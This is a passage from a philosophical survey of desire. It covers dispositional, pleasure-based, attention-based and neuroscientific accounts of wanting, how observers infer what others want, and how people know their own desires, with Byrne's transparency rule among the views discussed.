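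Robert Audi's *The Concept of Wanting* (1973) also analyzes wanting as a theoretical construct. Brandt later removed the feelings from his definition. As Piper explains in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, he came to hold that a person wants something if thinking that a certain act would tend to bring it about would make her more inclined to do that act. She wants a soufflé, for example, if the thought that cooking one would get her one makes her more inclined to cook. But Stampe's nervous tennis player satisfies this definition, because the thought that a certain serve will produce a double fault makes him more likely to serve that way. The earlier list would have excluded him, because he would not be glad to learn that he was about to double fault.

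### Pleasure without action

Because these feelings contribute so much to the definition, some philosophers have proposed defining desire by them alone. In the simple version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire, to desire p is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that p, and displeasure in its seeming that not-p. On this definition, the two parents differ in the right way, and Wendy the Weather Watcher wants snow although she can do nothing about it. Strawson, who invented the Weather Watchers, had a further reason for favouring pleasure. He held that no state can be about anything without consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire.

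On this simple version, Owen does not want the promotion, because the thought of having it gives him no pleasure. But the word "and" may make the definition too strict. A woman who wants her boiler to keep working may take no pleasure in its working until it breaks down. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, require only that a person who desires p be disposed to find the idea of p appealing *or* to find the idea of going without it unpleasant. If Owen could not bear the thought of being passed over, he might count as wanting the promotion on their view. He might also count as wanting not to get it, given how he feels about the job.

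Burdman objects that a depressed friend still wants you to do well at work, though he may be unable to feel joy about your promotion. A pleasure theorist can answer that the friend still has the disposition to feel pleased but depression is masking it, just as a telephone call can keep a man from making the tea he wants. This answer is reasonable for a depression that passes, but it would be strained for someone who had permanently lost the capacity for pleasure, because it is hard to see what would remain of the disposition.

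Other philosophers require both action and feeling. Sinhababu (2005) proposes in *What desire is* that someone who desires a thing will do whatever she consciously believes can bring it about, and that at least one of four links must hold between her beliefs about it and her pleasure or displeasure. For instance, she may be pleased when it starts to seem more likely, or displeased when it starts to seem less likely. The requirement about action needs softening, since a woman who wants coffee but also wants to sleep may not make coffee. On this analysis, Owen wants the promotion if his heart sinks a little whenever he hears of a strong rival, however much he dreads the job.

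### Can pleasure be defined without wanting?

All these definitions use the word "pleasure" or something like it. Brandt and Kim defined pleasure as any experience that causes a person to want it to continue. Their conditional about daydreams therefore means that if Owen daydreamed about the promotion, he would want to keep daydreaming about it. To understand that want, we would have to apply the list again and ask, among other things, whether he would enjoy daydreaming about his daydreams.

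The joint method of definition that Ramsey and Lewis used for belief and desire could deal with this. "Pleasure" would become a third blank in the description of how a person's states are connected, and none of the three words would be used to define another. But pleasure would then contribute less to the definition than its supporters hoped. They added it because the two parents seemed to differ in how they felt. If pleasure is only a state that makes people prolong whatever they are doing, the analysis has just added another disposition to act, though the acts may be mental.

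Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, thinks that accounts like Brandt and Kim's are also wrong about pleasure. A desire seems to be directed at something one does not already have, but people take pleasure in what they are experiencing. Present pleasure is not a desire for its object to continue either, since someone who finishes an onerous task is usually pleased but rarely wants to continue it or start another. Brandt and Kim could perhaps reply that he wants the feeling of relief to continue. But people do not obviously have such a desire each time they enjoy something, and assuming they have it merely because they are enjoying themselves would make the reply uninteresting.

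Carruthers reverses the order of explanation. He takes pleasure to be a representation of adaptive value, roughly how good something is for the organism, and displeasure to be a representation of disvalue. Both come in degrees and can be unconscious, as when the gut signals to lower parts of the brain that sugar or fat has arrived. To desire an outcome is to represent it in a way that includes pleasure. For example, when a person deciding whether to go to a party imagines going, the networks in his brain that assign value respond to what he imagines, and he thereby comes to represent the party as pleasant.

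This avoids the circle, since Carruthers explains pleasure without mentioning desire. But it is no longer a dispositional analysis, and it has surprising consequences, which he accepts. Desires can be correct or incorrect, as beliefs can, because they represent value. Only the intentions that result from them have the direction of fit of the shopper's list. Carruthers also distinguishes these desires from goals, so he could say that Owen had the promotion as a goal and was repelled by the thought of it. That seems a fair description, although many philosophers would say that having a goal is one way of wanting something.

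### Attention

T. M. Scanlon picked out a different inward effect, on attention. He held that a person desires p in the "directed-attention" sense if the thought of p keeps occurring to him in a favourable light, so that his attention turns insistently to what seems to count in favour of p. Janet's craving for a mango fits this description, because she can't stop thinking how sweet it would be.

As the encyclopedia entry notes, Scanlon offered this only as a sufficient condition, perhaps because it suits desires that are active at the moment. A sleeping father's attention is not turning to anything. One could extend the account to standing desires by requiring only a disposition to have one's attention drawn to such reasons. This disposition would then belong with the dispositions to pleasure and action.

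Owen thinks about the promotion constantly, but his attention goes to the budget meetings and the prospect of disciplining his friends. He therefore has no desire for the promotion in Scanlon's sense. Scanlon can still explain Owen's two years of work, because on his view judgements can motivate people by themselves. If Owen judged that an ambitious man of his age ought to be running a department, that judgement might have been enough to keep him working.

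The encyclopedia entry objects that the account covers too few kinds of attention. In its example, Katie wants Ohio State to win a football game, and she will notice any news of the game and anyone talking about it, whether or not these bear on why a win would be good. This seems true, but fear has the same effect. A man who dreads a diagnosis notices every article about the disease, and Owen would check his messages just as often whether he hoped for the job or dreaded it. Scanlon therefore had good reason to insist on the favourable light, because attention alone does not show whether a person wants something or fears it.

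### How many conditions, and how much does each count?

Theories that don't single out one effect of desire are called holistic. On the functionalist version, a desire is an internal state that plays enough of the roles people associate with desire. On the interpretationist version, which Davidson held, a desire is a state of the whole person, and he has it if his actions make it reasonable to interpret him as having it. Both versions depend on what counts as enough, either enough of the roles or enough behavior to support the interpretation.

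That word is hard to replace with a number. If a person had to satisfy all four of Brandt and Kim's conditionals, Wendy would not want snow, since she has no impulses to act. If one were sufficient, the tennis player would want to double fault. If any two were sufficient, one man could want a promotion because he satisfied the conditionals about joy and disappointment, and another because he satisfied those about daydreams and impulses, although they had no relevant disposition in common. Requiring three of the four works better, because it lets Wendy want snow, excludes the tennis player, and ensures that any two people who want the same thing share at least two of the dispositions. But the right number depends on how we divide the list. If we split the conditional about daydreams into one about imagining the first day in the job and another about imagining the years after it, three would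 no longer be the right number.

Giving the conditions different weights raises the same problem with strength. Burdman describes a psychiatrist who is attracted to a patient but also wants to behave properly and keep her career. She may feel the attraction more intensely and yet want the other things more. Burdman says that seeing his daughter again is among the things he wants most, but while he is confident that he will see her, the desire stays in the background and he gets on with his paper. If he came to think that he might not see her, he would be desperate, though he would want to see her just as much as before. He also cites an experiment by Laura Juliano and Thomas Brandon, in which smokers reported stronger cravings when the experimenters led them to expect a chance to smoke soon.

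Burdman concludes that a desire can be strong in several ways, such as how intensely we feel it, how far it moves us to act, how long it lasts and how often it comes back. None of these is the real measure, and which one matters depends on why we are asking. The same may be true of whether a person has the desire at all. Owen's manager, who wants to know whether Owen will take the job, should look at what he is disposed to do, while his wife, who wonders whether he will be happy in it, should ask about the dread.

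### Matching a stereotype

Schwitzgebel (2012) builds this looseness into his theory in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*. He holds that to have an attitude is mainly to have dispositions that match the stereotype for that attitude "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". A stereotype is the cluster of properties that people, by default well-educated English speakers, would regard as characteristic of someone with the attitude. They need not have thought about it beforehand. Nobody may ever have listed the signs of a nerdish love of squids, but most of us could if asked.

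He sorts the dispositions into three classes, which his 2024 essay illustrates with his wish that his daughter do well in school. The behavioural ones include dispositions to encourage her and not to interfere with her homework. The "phenomenal" ones concern conscious experience, such as feeling good when she succeeds and anxious when she doesn't seem to be working. The "cognitive" ones are dispositions to enter further states of mind, such as making plans for her education and rejecting the idea that she drop out for a career in fashion. All of them hold only other things being equal, since he won't encourage her to do her homework if the house is on fire. He compares having a desire to being an extravert, which also requires only that a person match the pattern closely enough.

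Schwitzgebel applies the same analysis to brief desires. If he wants a beer now, he is disposed to go to the fridge, to be disappointed if it is empty and to plan on getting the beer during a commercial break in the game. These dispositions vanish once he has the beer. A craving may accompany them, but it is at most a sign or surface manifestation of the desire. When the feeling occurs without the dispositions, he calls it a "wraith" of a desire. If a man feels a sudden longing to play the cello as he passes a music shop, but would turn down a free lesson the next day, he may have only a wraith of a desire.

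Schwitzgebel also denies that wanting something is sharply different from valuing it or believing it good. He once had a nineteen-year-old neighbour, whom he calls Ethan, who owned an expensive new pickup truck and could not afford a four-year university. Suppose Ethan lived his whole life that way. We could say that he wanted the truck more than the education, valued it more, or thought it more important, and Schwitzgebel thinks these descriptions differ only in emphasis. "Desire" perhaps stresses visceral attraction, while "value" stresses intellectual endorsement. This fits Owen's case fairly well, since it seems natural to say that he valued the promotion more than he wanted it. It also means that the mixed analysis will not sharply separate the two parents. The dutiful parent has part of the pattern for wanting to go to the meeting, and the eager parent has more of it.

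### Are the reactions part of the desire or effects of it?

Timothy Schroeder thinks that action, pleasure and attention are normal effects of desire, and that a desire could exist without any of them. In the same way, a doctor can diagnose measles from a rash and a fever, but the disease is the infection that causes them. Schroeder treats desire as a natural kind, a real category that science can investigate, and looks for whatever in the brain causes the familiar signs of wanting. He finds it in the reward system, which releases dopamine. When things go better than expected, a signal from this system strengthens the neural connections that were active just beforehand, so the animal becomes more likely to do the same again. On his theory, to desire p is to use representations of p to drive this kind of learning.

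Whether Owen wanted the promotion would then depend on how his brain had been learning. If each sign that he was likely to get it had reinforced the habits that preceded that sign, he wanted the promotion, whatever he felt about the letter. Neither he nor his friends could determine whether he wanted it by listing his feelings.

Many people find it hard to accept that, on this theory, an organism could desire sunny days without feeling good about them, minding clouds or being moved to do anything about the weather, as long as it could represent sunshine and learn in the right way. Schroeder can answer that ordinary ideas about a natural kind may be mistaken. Burdman also objects that the theory seems to imply that nobody ever consciously experiences a desire, and that a sceptic could accept all the facts about learning and still conclude that the brain contains nothing quite like desires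 as we usually think of them. He agrees that the power to shape learning may be one way in which a desire is strong, but sees no reason to make it the only one.

Carolyn Morillo had earlier used the same brain system to argue for a pleasure theory, identifying episodes of pleasure with the release of dopamine, and desires with episodes of pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has produced the best-known evidence against this. In experiments that he and Terry Robinson reported and reviewed in 1998, they injected rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine-releasing neurons. The rats stopped eating and drinking, and would have starved with food in front of them if the experimenters had not fed them by tube. To test whether the rats still enjoyed food, the experimenters ran sweet and bitter solutions into their mouths and recorded their reactions. A normal rat licks its lips at a sweet taste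 and gapes at a bitter one, and human babies make similar faces. The injected rats reacted to sugar as normal rats do.

In 2003, Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues tested the reverse case with mutant mice that had about 70 per cent more dopamine than usual outside their nerve cells. These mice left the start of a runway sooner than normal mice and paused less on the way to a sweet reward, but they showed no greater signs of enjoyment when they tasted sugar. Berridge describes such results as a separation of "wanting" from "liking". He puts "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish the pull that a reward, or a reminder of it, exerts on an animal from a person's considered desire for a goal. Owen's two years of planning are therefore not obviously a case of "wanting" without "liking".

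The experiments make it very hard to believe that dopamine release simply is pleasure. They are less damaging to other pleasure theories. The rats enjoyed sugar once it was in their mouths, which Carruthers would call consummatory pleasure, but their reactions do not show whether the *prospect* of sugar attracted them. Smithies and Weiss, who tie desire to feelings about prospects, could say that the rats had lost this attraction.

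The results matter more for Brandt and Kim's comparison with theoretical terms. A tendency to pursue something and a tendency to enjoy it usually go together, but they depend on partly different processes, and an experimenter can change one without changing the other. Desire may therefore lack a single state that makes all the conditionals true, unlike the magnetised bar, which has one. Schroeder can reply that the reward system is still the common cause of both tendencies and that pleasure has other causes as well. The encyclopedia entry mentions some support for this reply: certain drugs produce pleasure without acting through the reward system. A holistic theory can allow for the separation more easily, because it doesn't require the reactions always to occur together.

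### Is there anything further to find out about Owen?

Schroeder has criticised theories like Schwitzgebel's as messy, because they seem to give up science's help in explaining why the dispositions occur together. Schwitzgebel answers that neither brain imaging nor theories of internal representation currently provide better categories for what we care about when we say what people want. He suspects that most everyday words for attitudes pick out "a misaligned plurality" of structures in the brain. Berridge's results fit this suspicion, but they also show that scientists can discover facts about motivation that no ordinary stereotype contains.

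Schwitzgebel imagines two cases to show that hidden structure is not what matters. In the first, aliens from Beta Hydri trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, picture with pleasure going home loaded with molybdenum, and plan how to get more. He thinks we would say that they valued molybdenum over gold even if they turned out to be made of balsa wood. In the second, a scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in the brain of a woman named Andi, who would guess three feet if asked and would be astonished to learn the truth. He thinks we should deny that she believes the sentence. These cases are persuasive about how we use the words now, but less persuasive against Schroeder, because he expects to revise how we use them.

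Many people match a stereotype only in part. Schwitzgebel describes Alfred, who owes his career to an older manager called Bertie. Alfred tells his wife that he is grateful, and sometimes feels it, but he also resents the connection and sees Bertie mostly from a sense of obligation. Schwitzgebel says that Alfred is "kind of" grateful, and that once we have described Alfred's dispositions there is "nothing more to report". He says much the same about a dieter who longs for chocolate cake, plans ways to avoid it and perhaps eats it anyway. Ashwell would say that the dieter has two conflicting desires. Schwitzgebel allows that description, but he prefers to say that the dieter has a mixed set of dispositions, as a person may be partly extraverted and partly introverted.

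On this view Owen kind of wanted the promotion, and nobody could improve on that answer by investigating further. But if Heathwood is right that "want" has two senses, a better answer is that Owen wanted the promotion in the broad sense, since he pursued it voluntarily, but not in the narrow sense, since it never appealed to him. "Kind of" would not distinguish the two senses. Schwitzgebel could accept both statements as useful summaries of the same dispositions, but then he could not say that every simple answer is equally inadequate.

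We may also be able to explain why Owen worked so hard by adding another conditional to the list, without assuming a hidden fact beneath his dispositions. Perhaps he would have lost interest in the post as soon as his father stopped asking about his career. If so, knowing this would help us understand much better what he had wanted.

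## How does an observer work out what someone wants?

Owen's sister suspects that he wanted to run his department only because their father kept asking about his career. She can't test this directly, because their father still asks every Sunday. But she knows what Owen did to get the post and what he gave up for it, including a transfer he used to talk about constantly. She saw his face when he read the letter. He has told her what he wants, though his answers have varied. She also remembers that Owen let an important deadline pass when their father spent a month in hospital and asked about nothing. She uses this evidence to try to work out what Owen would do in circumstances that have never arisen, such as their father losing interest for good.

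Her evidence may fit several accounts of what Owen wanted. Philosophers say that conduct "underdetermines" desire, meaning that different desires could have produced the same conduct. This is partly because what people do depends on their beliefs as well as their desires.

### The price of a ticket

Suppose a man will pay at most 2 dollars for a raffle ticket that may win him a fountain pen. Assume that the ticket's value to him is his estimate of his chance of winning multiplied by the pen's value to him. He may think he has a 20 per cent chance of winning a pen worth 10 dollars to him (0.2 × 10 = 2), or a 40 per cent chance of winning a pen worth 5 dollars to him (0.4 × 5 = 2). Any other chance and value that multiply to 2 would also fit, so an observer who knows only the most he will pay can't work out how much he wants the pen.

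An observer could learn more by making him other offers. She could offer to sell him the pen outright, or a slip of paper that pays 10 dollars in cash if his ticket wins.

| Offer | Most he would pay if he sees a 20% chance and values the pen at $10 | Most he would pay if he sees a 40% chance and values the pen at $5 |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket | $2 | $2 |
| The pen itself | $10 | $5 |
| A slip paying $10 if the ticket wins | $2 | $4 |

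How much he would pay for the pen depends on how much he wants it and not on his chances in the raffle, and the reverse is true of the slip. Either offer would therefore separate the two explanations, and making both lets the observer check her assumptions. If he would pay 10 dollars for the pen and 4 for the slip, those assumptions imply that he would pay 4 for the ticket. He will pay only 2, so at least one of them would be wrong.

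In that case he may have been careless, or he may have changed his mind between offers. The method assumes that his opinion of his chances and his liking for the pen stay the same, and that each dollar matters to him as much as the next. It also assumes that he wants the ticket only for the pen. If 50 cents of what he pays is for the fun of the raffle, the chance of the pen is worth only $1.50 to him. Making the offers may also change the answer, since he might reasonably wonder whether the raffle is fixed if a stranger offers him bets on his ticket.

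Computer methods for inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour often rely on a similar assumption. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) explains that they treat the agent as choosing the best available action, apart from some random error. But people's errors are often not random. If the man walked past a shop selling the same pen for 6 dollars because he was looking at his phone, such a method could wrongly count that as evidence that the pen was worth less than 6 dollars to him.

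### Rival explanations of a choice

Psychologists have used the same idea to describe how ordinary people interpret each other. On the "inverse planning" model, an observer assumes that people choose actions whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks, and infers from the action what the person wanted. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, give the example of Alice, who walks past Korean and Lebanese food trucks to reach a Mexican one. We infer that she knew the Mexican truck was there and that she prefers Mexican food. We could not infer the preference if the Mexican truck had been the only one in the street.

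Their own experiments, with 1,554 participants, concern choices with several possible explanations. In one story, two people either take bites from the same burrito, fetch a knife and divide it, or go without. Biting from the same burrito might mean that they badly want it, that the knives are far away, or that they are intimate enough not to mind. Participants treated sharing as stronger evidence of wanting the food when the two had a formal relationship, because they would have had to overcome more awkwardness. When the two were intimate, participants treated declining to share as stronger evidence that they didn't want it. Participants also thought that sharing was weaker evidence that the two were intimate if they were very hungry or if a knife was hard to get.

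A model that weighed desire, effort and discomfort together matched the average judgements about desire and effort with a correlation of 0.991. This is good evidence about how people reason, but it can't show that they reason correctly, since the characters were invented and there was no further fact about how much they wanted the burrito.

Experiments also tend to make the task easier than it is in life. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), participants watched someone make a move with building blocks and judged which of two finished structures the person was aiming at. Owen's sister has to think of the possibilities herself. Chen and colleagues stress that everyday observers must do this, and they used a language model to generate the alternatives for each story.

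### Hidden and pretended desires

The man with the ticket at least does something, but a masked desire may never show in action. *Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown 2019) describes a woman named Portia who wants a Porsche and is disposed to buy one, but never does because she also wants not to be ruined. Someone who knew only what she bought could not distinguish her from a woman with no interest in cars. He would have to see her turn to look at a Porsche in the street, hear her talk about it, or find out what she would do if the price fell by 90%.

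The opposite mistake is to see a desire where there is none. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle compares a clown who trips on purpose with a clumsy man who trips by accident. The two falls may look exactly alike. Ryle argues that the clown's fall is the exercise of a skill, and denies that his purpose is a second, hidden performance in his head. An observer can recognise the skill from other things the clown does, such as falling where the children can see him and without hurting himself.

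Pretenders are harder to detect because they copy the pattern too. Ryle would test a man who professes devotion to a cause by seeing how he acts when it requires half his fortune or his life. We can rarely arrange this, and we can't openly examine someone's motives as we can his long division. If a conceited man knows that we are testing him for conceit, he may behave modestly out of conceit. Ryle still thinks the worry that everyone might always be pretending is empty, because a hypocrite has to imitate sincere people and couldn't fool us unless we were usually right about them. This reasonably answers the general doubt, but it helps little with a particular skilled hypocrite. Ryle's test can also fail a sincere man, who, like Portia, may want something without wanting to be ruined by it.

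### Why Millie does not drink the milk

An observer who knows that someone wants milk may still not know what she will do. Suppose Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. She could drink the spoiled milk, but she doesn't. Grant and Phillips-Brown think that she wants to drink milk even though she is not disposed to drink the only milk she believes she can get.

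If so, wanting p cannot be the same as being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring about p. Grant and Phillips-Brown keep the idea that people are disposed to satisfy their desires. But on their view, Millie can truly say she wants to drink milk even if some kinds of milk would not satisfy her desire. They call such a desire "ways-specific" because it is satisfied only if what she wants comes about in certain ways.

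One could object that Millie doesn't want milk, only fresh milk. One reply is to compare her with two people at a party who say that they live in Paris. Brigitte lives just outside the city limits and has to take her statement back if pressed. Yannick lives in the Marais, a district of Paris, so he has only been less specific than he could have been and has nothing to take back. Millie seems to be like Yannick, in that she can agree that she wants fresh milk without taking back the statement that she wants milk.

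Millie sees nothing attractive in sour, lumpy milk, whereas Portia sees something attractive in the Porsche, so it is less plausible that Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk and that her wish not to be sick masks the disposition. Trina's case is clearer. She wants a tree planted by tonight to block her view of a neighbour's plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David*, but the only trees available are bonsais, and she does nothing about getting one. She has no objection to a bonsai and would not mind if someone else planted it, so there is no competing desire to mask a disposition. Trina wants a tree only as a means to blocking the view, which may be enough to explain her indifference, but an observer who knew only that she wanted a tree would still have predicted wrongly.

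So dispositions are evidence of exactly what a person wants. To find out what would satisfy Millie, we could offer her skimmed milk, warm milk and oat milk and see which she takes. A defender of the dispositional definition can accept this, as long as he applies the definition to her exact desire and not to the few words she uses to report it.

### Why attributing desires seems easy

People start to work out what others want as toddlers. In *Early Reasoning About Desires*, Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) gave 159 children aged 14 or 18 months a bowl of crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli. The experimenter tasted both, showing pleasure at one and disgust at the other. She then held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked for some. The 14-month-olds gave her whichever food they liked themselves, but the 18-month-olds gave her the food she had seemed to like, even when it was the broccoli.

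Infants also seem to have some of the expectations that the ticket example requires. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* cites an experiment in which ten-month-olds inferred how much an agent valued a goal from how steep a hill it would climb to reach it. According to *Calculated Feelings*, 11-month-olds who have seen a woman collect white balls expect her to take white ones from a box of mostly red balls. If she can't see into the box, they expect her to take mostly red ones, so they treat what she takes as depending on what she can see as well as on her goal.

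By contrast, children usually take longer to understand that somebody can have a false belief. On the standard five-task scale described in *Desires and beliefs*, children first grasp that people want different things, and grasp false belief only at the fourth step. deAlwis (2025), in *Factive Mentalizing and the Attribution of Desire*, finds this puzzling. A child who understands that a woman wants broccoli must represent something that hasn't happened and that the child wouldn't want herself. This counts against the popular explanation that false beliefs are hard because the child must keep in mind a picture of the world that differs from her own. deAlwis thinks the best remaining explanation is that other people's desires are obvious from their actions, whereas working out their beliefs takes harder inferences.

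This is compatible with underdetermination if what is obvious is fairly rough. The toddlers used a grimace to choose between two bowls, and they did not have to say how much the experimenter wanted broccoli or why. A judgement can also be easy without being reliable. *When shapes are more than shapes* quotes a three-year-old who watched a film of moving geometric shapes and explained that the daddy was chasing the little one, failed to catch him, "got mad and broke the house".

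### Ryle on oneself and others

Ryle thought that a person learns about himself in much the same way as his acquaintances do. His position is more careful than the old joke that makes it sound absurd, in which one behaviourist greets another with "You're fine! How am I?" The familiar picture of Ryle as someone whose sound points about behaviour others absorbed long ago is a fundamental misunderstanding, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*.

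*The Concept of Mind* describes a teacher who learns that a pupil is lazy and ambitious by following his work and noticing his excuses. Someone who studies himself this way has more evidence, because he is always present when he makes excuses, hears what he silently says to himself, and can catch himself daydreaming. But he is in some ways a worse judge, because he is also the person being judged. He may also have evidence he can't interpret. For example, he may vividly remember yesterday's twinge without knowing whether it was compassion or guilt.

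This is very plausible about Owen, who might need his sister's help to see why he wanted the post, but much less plausible about a man who wants a cup of tea. The extra data don't help explain how Byrne's Jim knows that he wants tea, because he can say so without first catching himself picturing a teapot or murmuring about tea.

Ryle has a partial answer. He says that a man whistling a tune knows what he is whistling without listening to find out, because he is ready for the next bar and ready to say what he is doing if someone asks. Perhaps Jim knows that he wants tea in the same way, by being ready to accept a cup and ready to say "yes, please". But this assumes Jim's readiness to give the right answer without looking for evidence, which is what we wanted to understand.

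### What "I want some tea" tells each of them

Ryle called a remark like "I want some tea" an avowal, which here means a first-person statement of a present attitude, made without citing evidence. He thought people mainly use "I want" to ask for things and not to give information about themselves, so it would be silly to reply "how do you know?" He compared such remarks to other unguarded talk. A lorry driver who urgently asks the way to London shows that he is anxious to find it, without saying anything about his state of mind. A man annoyed by a knotted shoelace may tug at it or speak crossly about it, and both come from the same annoyance.

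This explains why an avowal is evidence for an observer. If Jim is being frank, saying that he wants tea is one of the things that wanting tea disposes him to do, like reaching for the cup. It is often better evidence than reaching for the cup, because it can settle questions that the act leaves open. The man with the ticket can say that he has always wanted that pen but doubts he will win it. Millie can tell us at once whether oat milk would do. People can lie, and they are sometimes wrong about what they want, but without avowals we have much less evidence. Francisco (1974), in *Wants and Acts*, points out that we have only behavioural grounds for attributing desires to animals and babies, and he doubts that they obviously have any. Most people would say that a dog scratching at the door wants something, even if they can't tell whether it wants to be in the garden or to chase a squirrel.

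Ryle's account works less well for the speaker. "I want some tea" can be true or false as well as being a request, and Jim can reason from it that he had better buy milk on the way. So he seems to know that it is true. Ryle says that we "eavesdrop" on our own remarks, spoken or silent, and then describe the frame of mind they disclose. Jim could do this, but if it were his only way of knowing, he would learn that he wanted tea by hearing himself ask for it. His colleague can reasonably cite his remark as evidence that he wants tea, just as a nurse can cite a patient's groan as evidence of pain. But the patient did not groan because he had found evidence of his pain, and Jim did not need to consult his own remark before making it.

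## How does a person know what he wants without watching himself?

Jim can say he wants tea before he has reached for a cup, pictured a teapot or heard himself ask for tea. Some philosophers think he has an inner sense, a mechanism in his brain that detects his desires. Others think a rational person knows what he wants simply by wanting it. On a transparency account, Jim finds out by thinking about the tea, not about himself. Some philosophers hold that people work out what they want by asking what is causing their thoughts and feelings.

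### An inner sense

John Locke thought that we perceive the workings of our own minds much as we perceive things outside us, and he suggested calling this ability "internal Sense". In D. M. Armstrong's modern version, which William Lycan also defends, the brain contains a scanner that monitors a person's mental states. Suppose Jim comes to want tea. The scanner registers the desire and causes him to believe that he wants tea. He does not reason his way to this belief, so he has nothing to say if someone asks how he knows.

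Byrne calls this theory "extravagant" because it requires a capacity that we use only for knowing our own minds. He prefers an "economical" theory that uses only abilities we need for other purposes, such as ordinary perception and reasoning. Extravagance is not a strong objection by itself, since the brain may well contain many special-purpose mechanisms. But Byrne also argues that if people knew what they believed by reasoning and what they felt by a scanner, some of them should have a broken scanner and perfectly good reasoning. Asked whether her shin itched, such a person would say "Well, probably, since I just caught myself scratching it," but nobody like this seems to exist.

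This argument works only against someone who combines scanning with another method. If we knew all our states of mind by scanning, a person whose scanner broke would have to learn about his whole mind by watching himself. Sydney Shoemaker called such a person "self-blind" and argued that nobody could be self-blind and still be rational.

### Knowing a desire by having it

In Shoemaker's example, Pam asks Jim, "Shall I give you some tea?" If Jim is rational and wants tea, he will normally say yes. If he also understands what wanting is, he will say yes to "Do you want some tea?" whenever he would say yes to the offer. He therefore needs no scanner to detect his desire. On Armstrong's theory, Jim's desire causes a separate belief about it, and the causal process could fail. Shoemaker thought that a rational person who has the concept of desire cannot want something without knowing that he wants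 it, a view philosophers call self-intimation.

He was once less confident about this. According to Lawlor's *Knowing What One Wants* (2009), he noticed that a person can answer the request "Tell me some of your beliefs" by listing things that are true, but he could find no similar formula for desires.

The offer test can also go wrong in both directions. Byrne would say yes to dinner with his tedious companion, though he does not want to go. The woman who wants coffee but also wants to sleep will turn the coffee down. Shoemaker did say that the rational person gives the expected answer only if other things are equal. But then Jim can learn what he wants from his answer only if he can recognise when other things are not equal, which seems to require some knowledge of his desires.

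Lawlor finds self-intimation very plausible for simple desires, such as wanting a headache to stop. She doubts it in other cases, because rational people who fully understand what wanting is may not know whether they want to move to the city, or even to buy a certain pair of shoes. One could reply that they have no desire either way until they make up their minds, which may be true of the shoes but is harder to believe about someone who feels that she already wants one thing or the other and can't tell which.

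### Thinking about the tea

Transparency accounts begin with a remark about belief by Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, he wrote in 1982, you attend to the same outward facts as you would if he asked whether there *will* be one. Byrne turns this remark into a rule:

*If p, believe that you believe that p.*

Inferring "I believe that it is raining" from "it is raining" leads to a true conclusion, although the fact that it is raining is poor evidence that anyone in particular believes it. Whoever applies this rule already believes that it is raining, so his conclusion is true even if the rain has stopped without his noticing. Byrne calls such a rule "self-verifying".

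Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich thought that nothing similar could work for desire, because they saw no way to turn "What do you want to do?" into a question about the world. Byrne answers with an example in which a companion asks him whether he wants to have dinner at a sushi bar across town or an Indian restaurant over the road. He considers the food, the Indian restaurant's garish décor and the bother of crossing town, few of which are facts about his own mind. He decides that the Indian restaurant is the best option and says he wants to go there. This suggests that if doing something is the best option, you should believe that you want to do it.

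The word "best" causes two problems. Byrne might know that he would also like to go to the sushi bar, although he thinks it only second best. And his dinner with the tedious companion was the best option he had, but he knew that he did not want to go. So he replaces "best" with "desirable", in the dictionary sense that covers what is pleasant, delectable or excellent:

*If φing is a desirable option, believe that you want to φ.*

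The sushi bar is desirable even though it is Byrne's second choice. If the Indian restaurant, his first choice, turns out to be closed, he will happily cross town to the sushi bar and won't start thinking about the leftovers at home. The tedious dinner is the best option but isn't desirable at all. Jim thinks that a cup of tea would be hot and refreshing, and concludes that he wants one.

The rule would be useless if "desirable" meant "desired", because Jim would have to know that he wanted tea before he could apply it. Byrne replies that people seldom weigh their own desires. Suppose he sees colleagues discussing the mind–body problem in the department lounge. He wonders whether they would applaud his remarks or catch him in a terrible fallacy, but he does not wonder whether he wants to join in. This is a good answer, because he can find the applause attractive without knowing that he wants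 it, even if it attracts him only because he wants it.

In his later book he allows that the relevant sense of "desirable" is easy to miss. *Eyes Directed Outwards* (Conlan, Merlo and Wright, 2020), a review of that book, objects that everyone understands the question "Do I want to?", so it would be odd to settle it by answering a question that is easy to misunderstand. This objection is not very serious, since people often follow rules they would find hard to state, such as the rules of their own grammar.

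### The man on the sofa

Unlike the rule about belief, the rule about desire can lead to a false conclusion. Byrne imagines lying miserably on the sofa on a sunny day. He knows that a bicycle ride by the river would cheer him up, so he knows that cycling is desirable, but he does not want to go. He has no stronger desire to stay, since he does not care at all either way. Byrne thinks such cases are unusual. People mostly want what they believe to be desirable, even when that belief is false, so he calls the rule "practically" self-verifying. He thinks this is enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who denies that we can gain knowledge by following the rule.

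The man on the sofa also *knows* that he doesn't want to go cycling, so something must keep him from applying the rule. Byrne therefore adds an exception. A person will not conclude that he wants to φ if he believes that he intends to do something else, that he can't do both, and that the other thing is neither desirable nor better overall. The man on the sofa is unusual because he intends to stay there while seeing little to be said for it. Believing that he won't go cycling would not be enough to stop him from applying the rule, since Byrne may want to read a certain book this evening and know that he won't because he doesn't have it with him. Intending to do something else would not be enough either, since Byrne may choose the Indian restaurant and still know that he wanted sushi too.

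This explains why the man does not conclude that he wants to cycle, but not yet how he knows that he doesn't want to. Byrne has him reason that his bicycle is right there, that there is nothing to be said for the sofa, and that if he really wanted to go, nothing would be stopping him. This is good reasoning, but Pam could reason about him in much the same way if she knew what he thought of the sofa. The question was how a person can know what he wants without this sort of inference.

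### Valuing without wanting, and wanting without valuing

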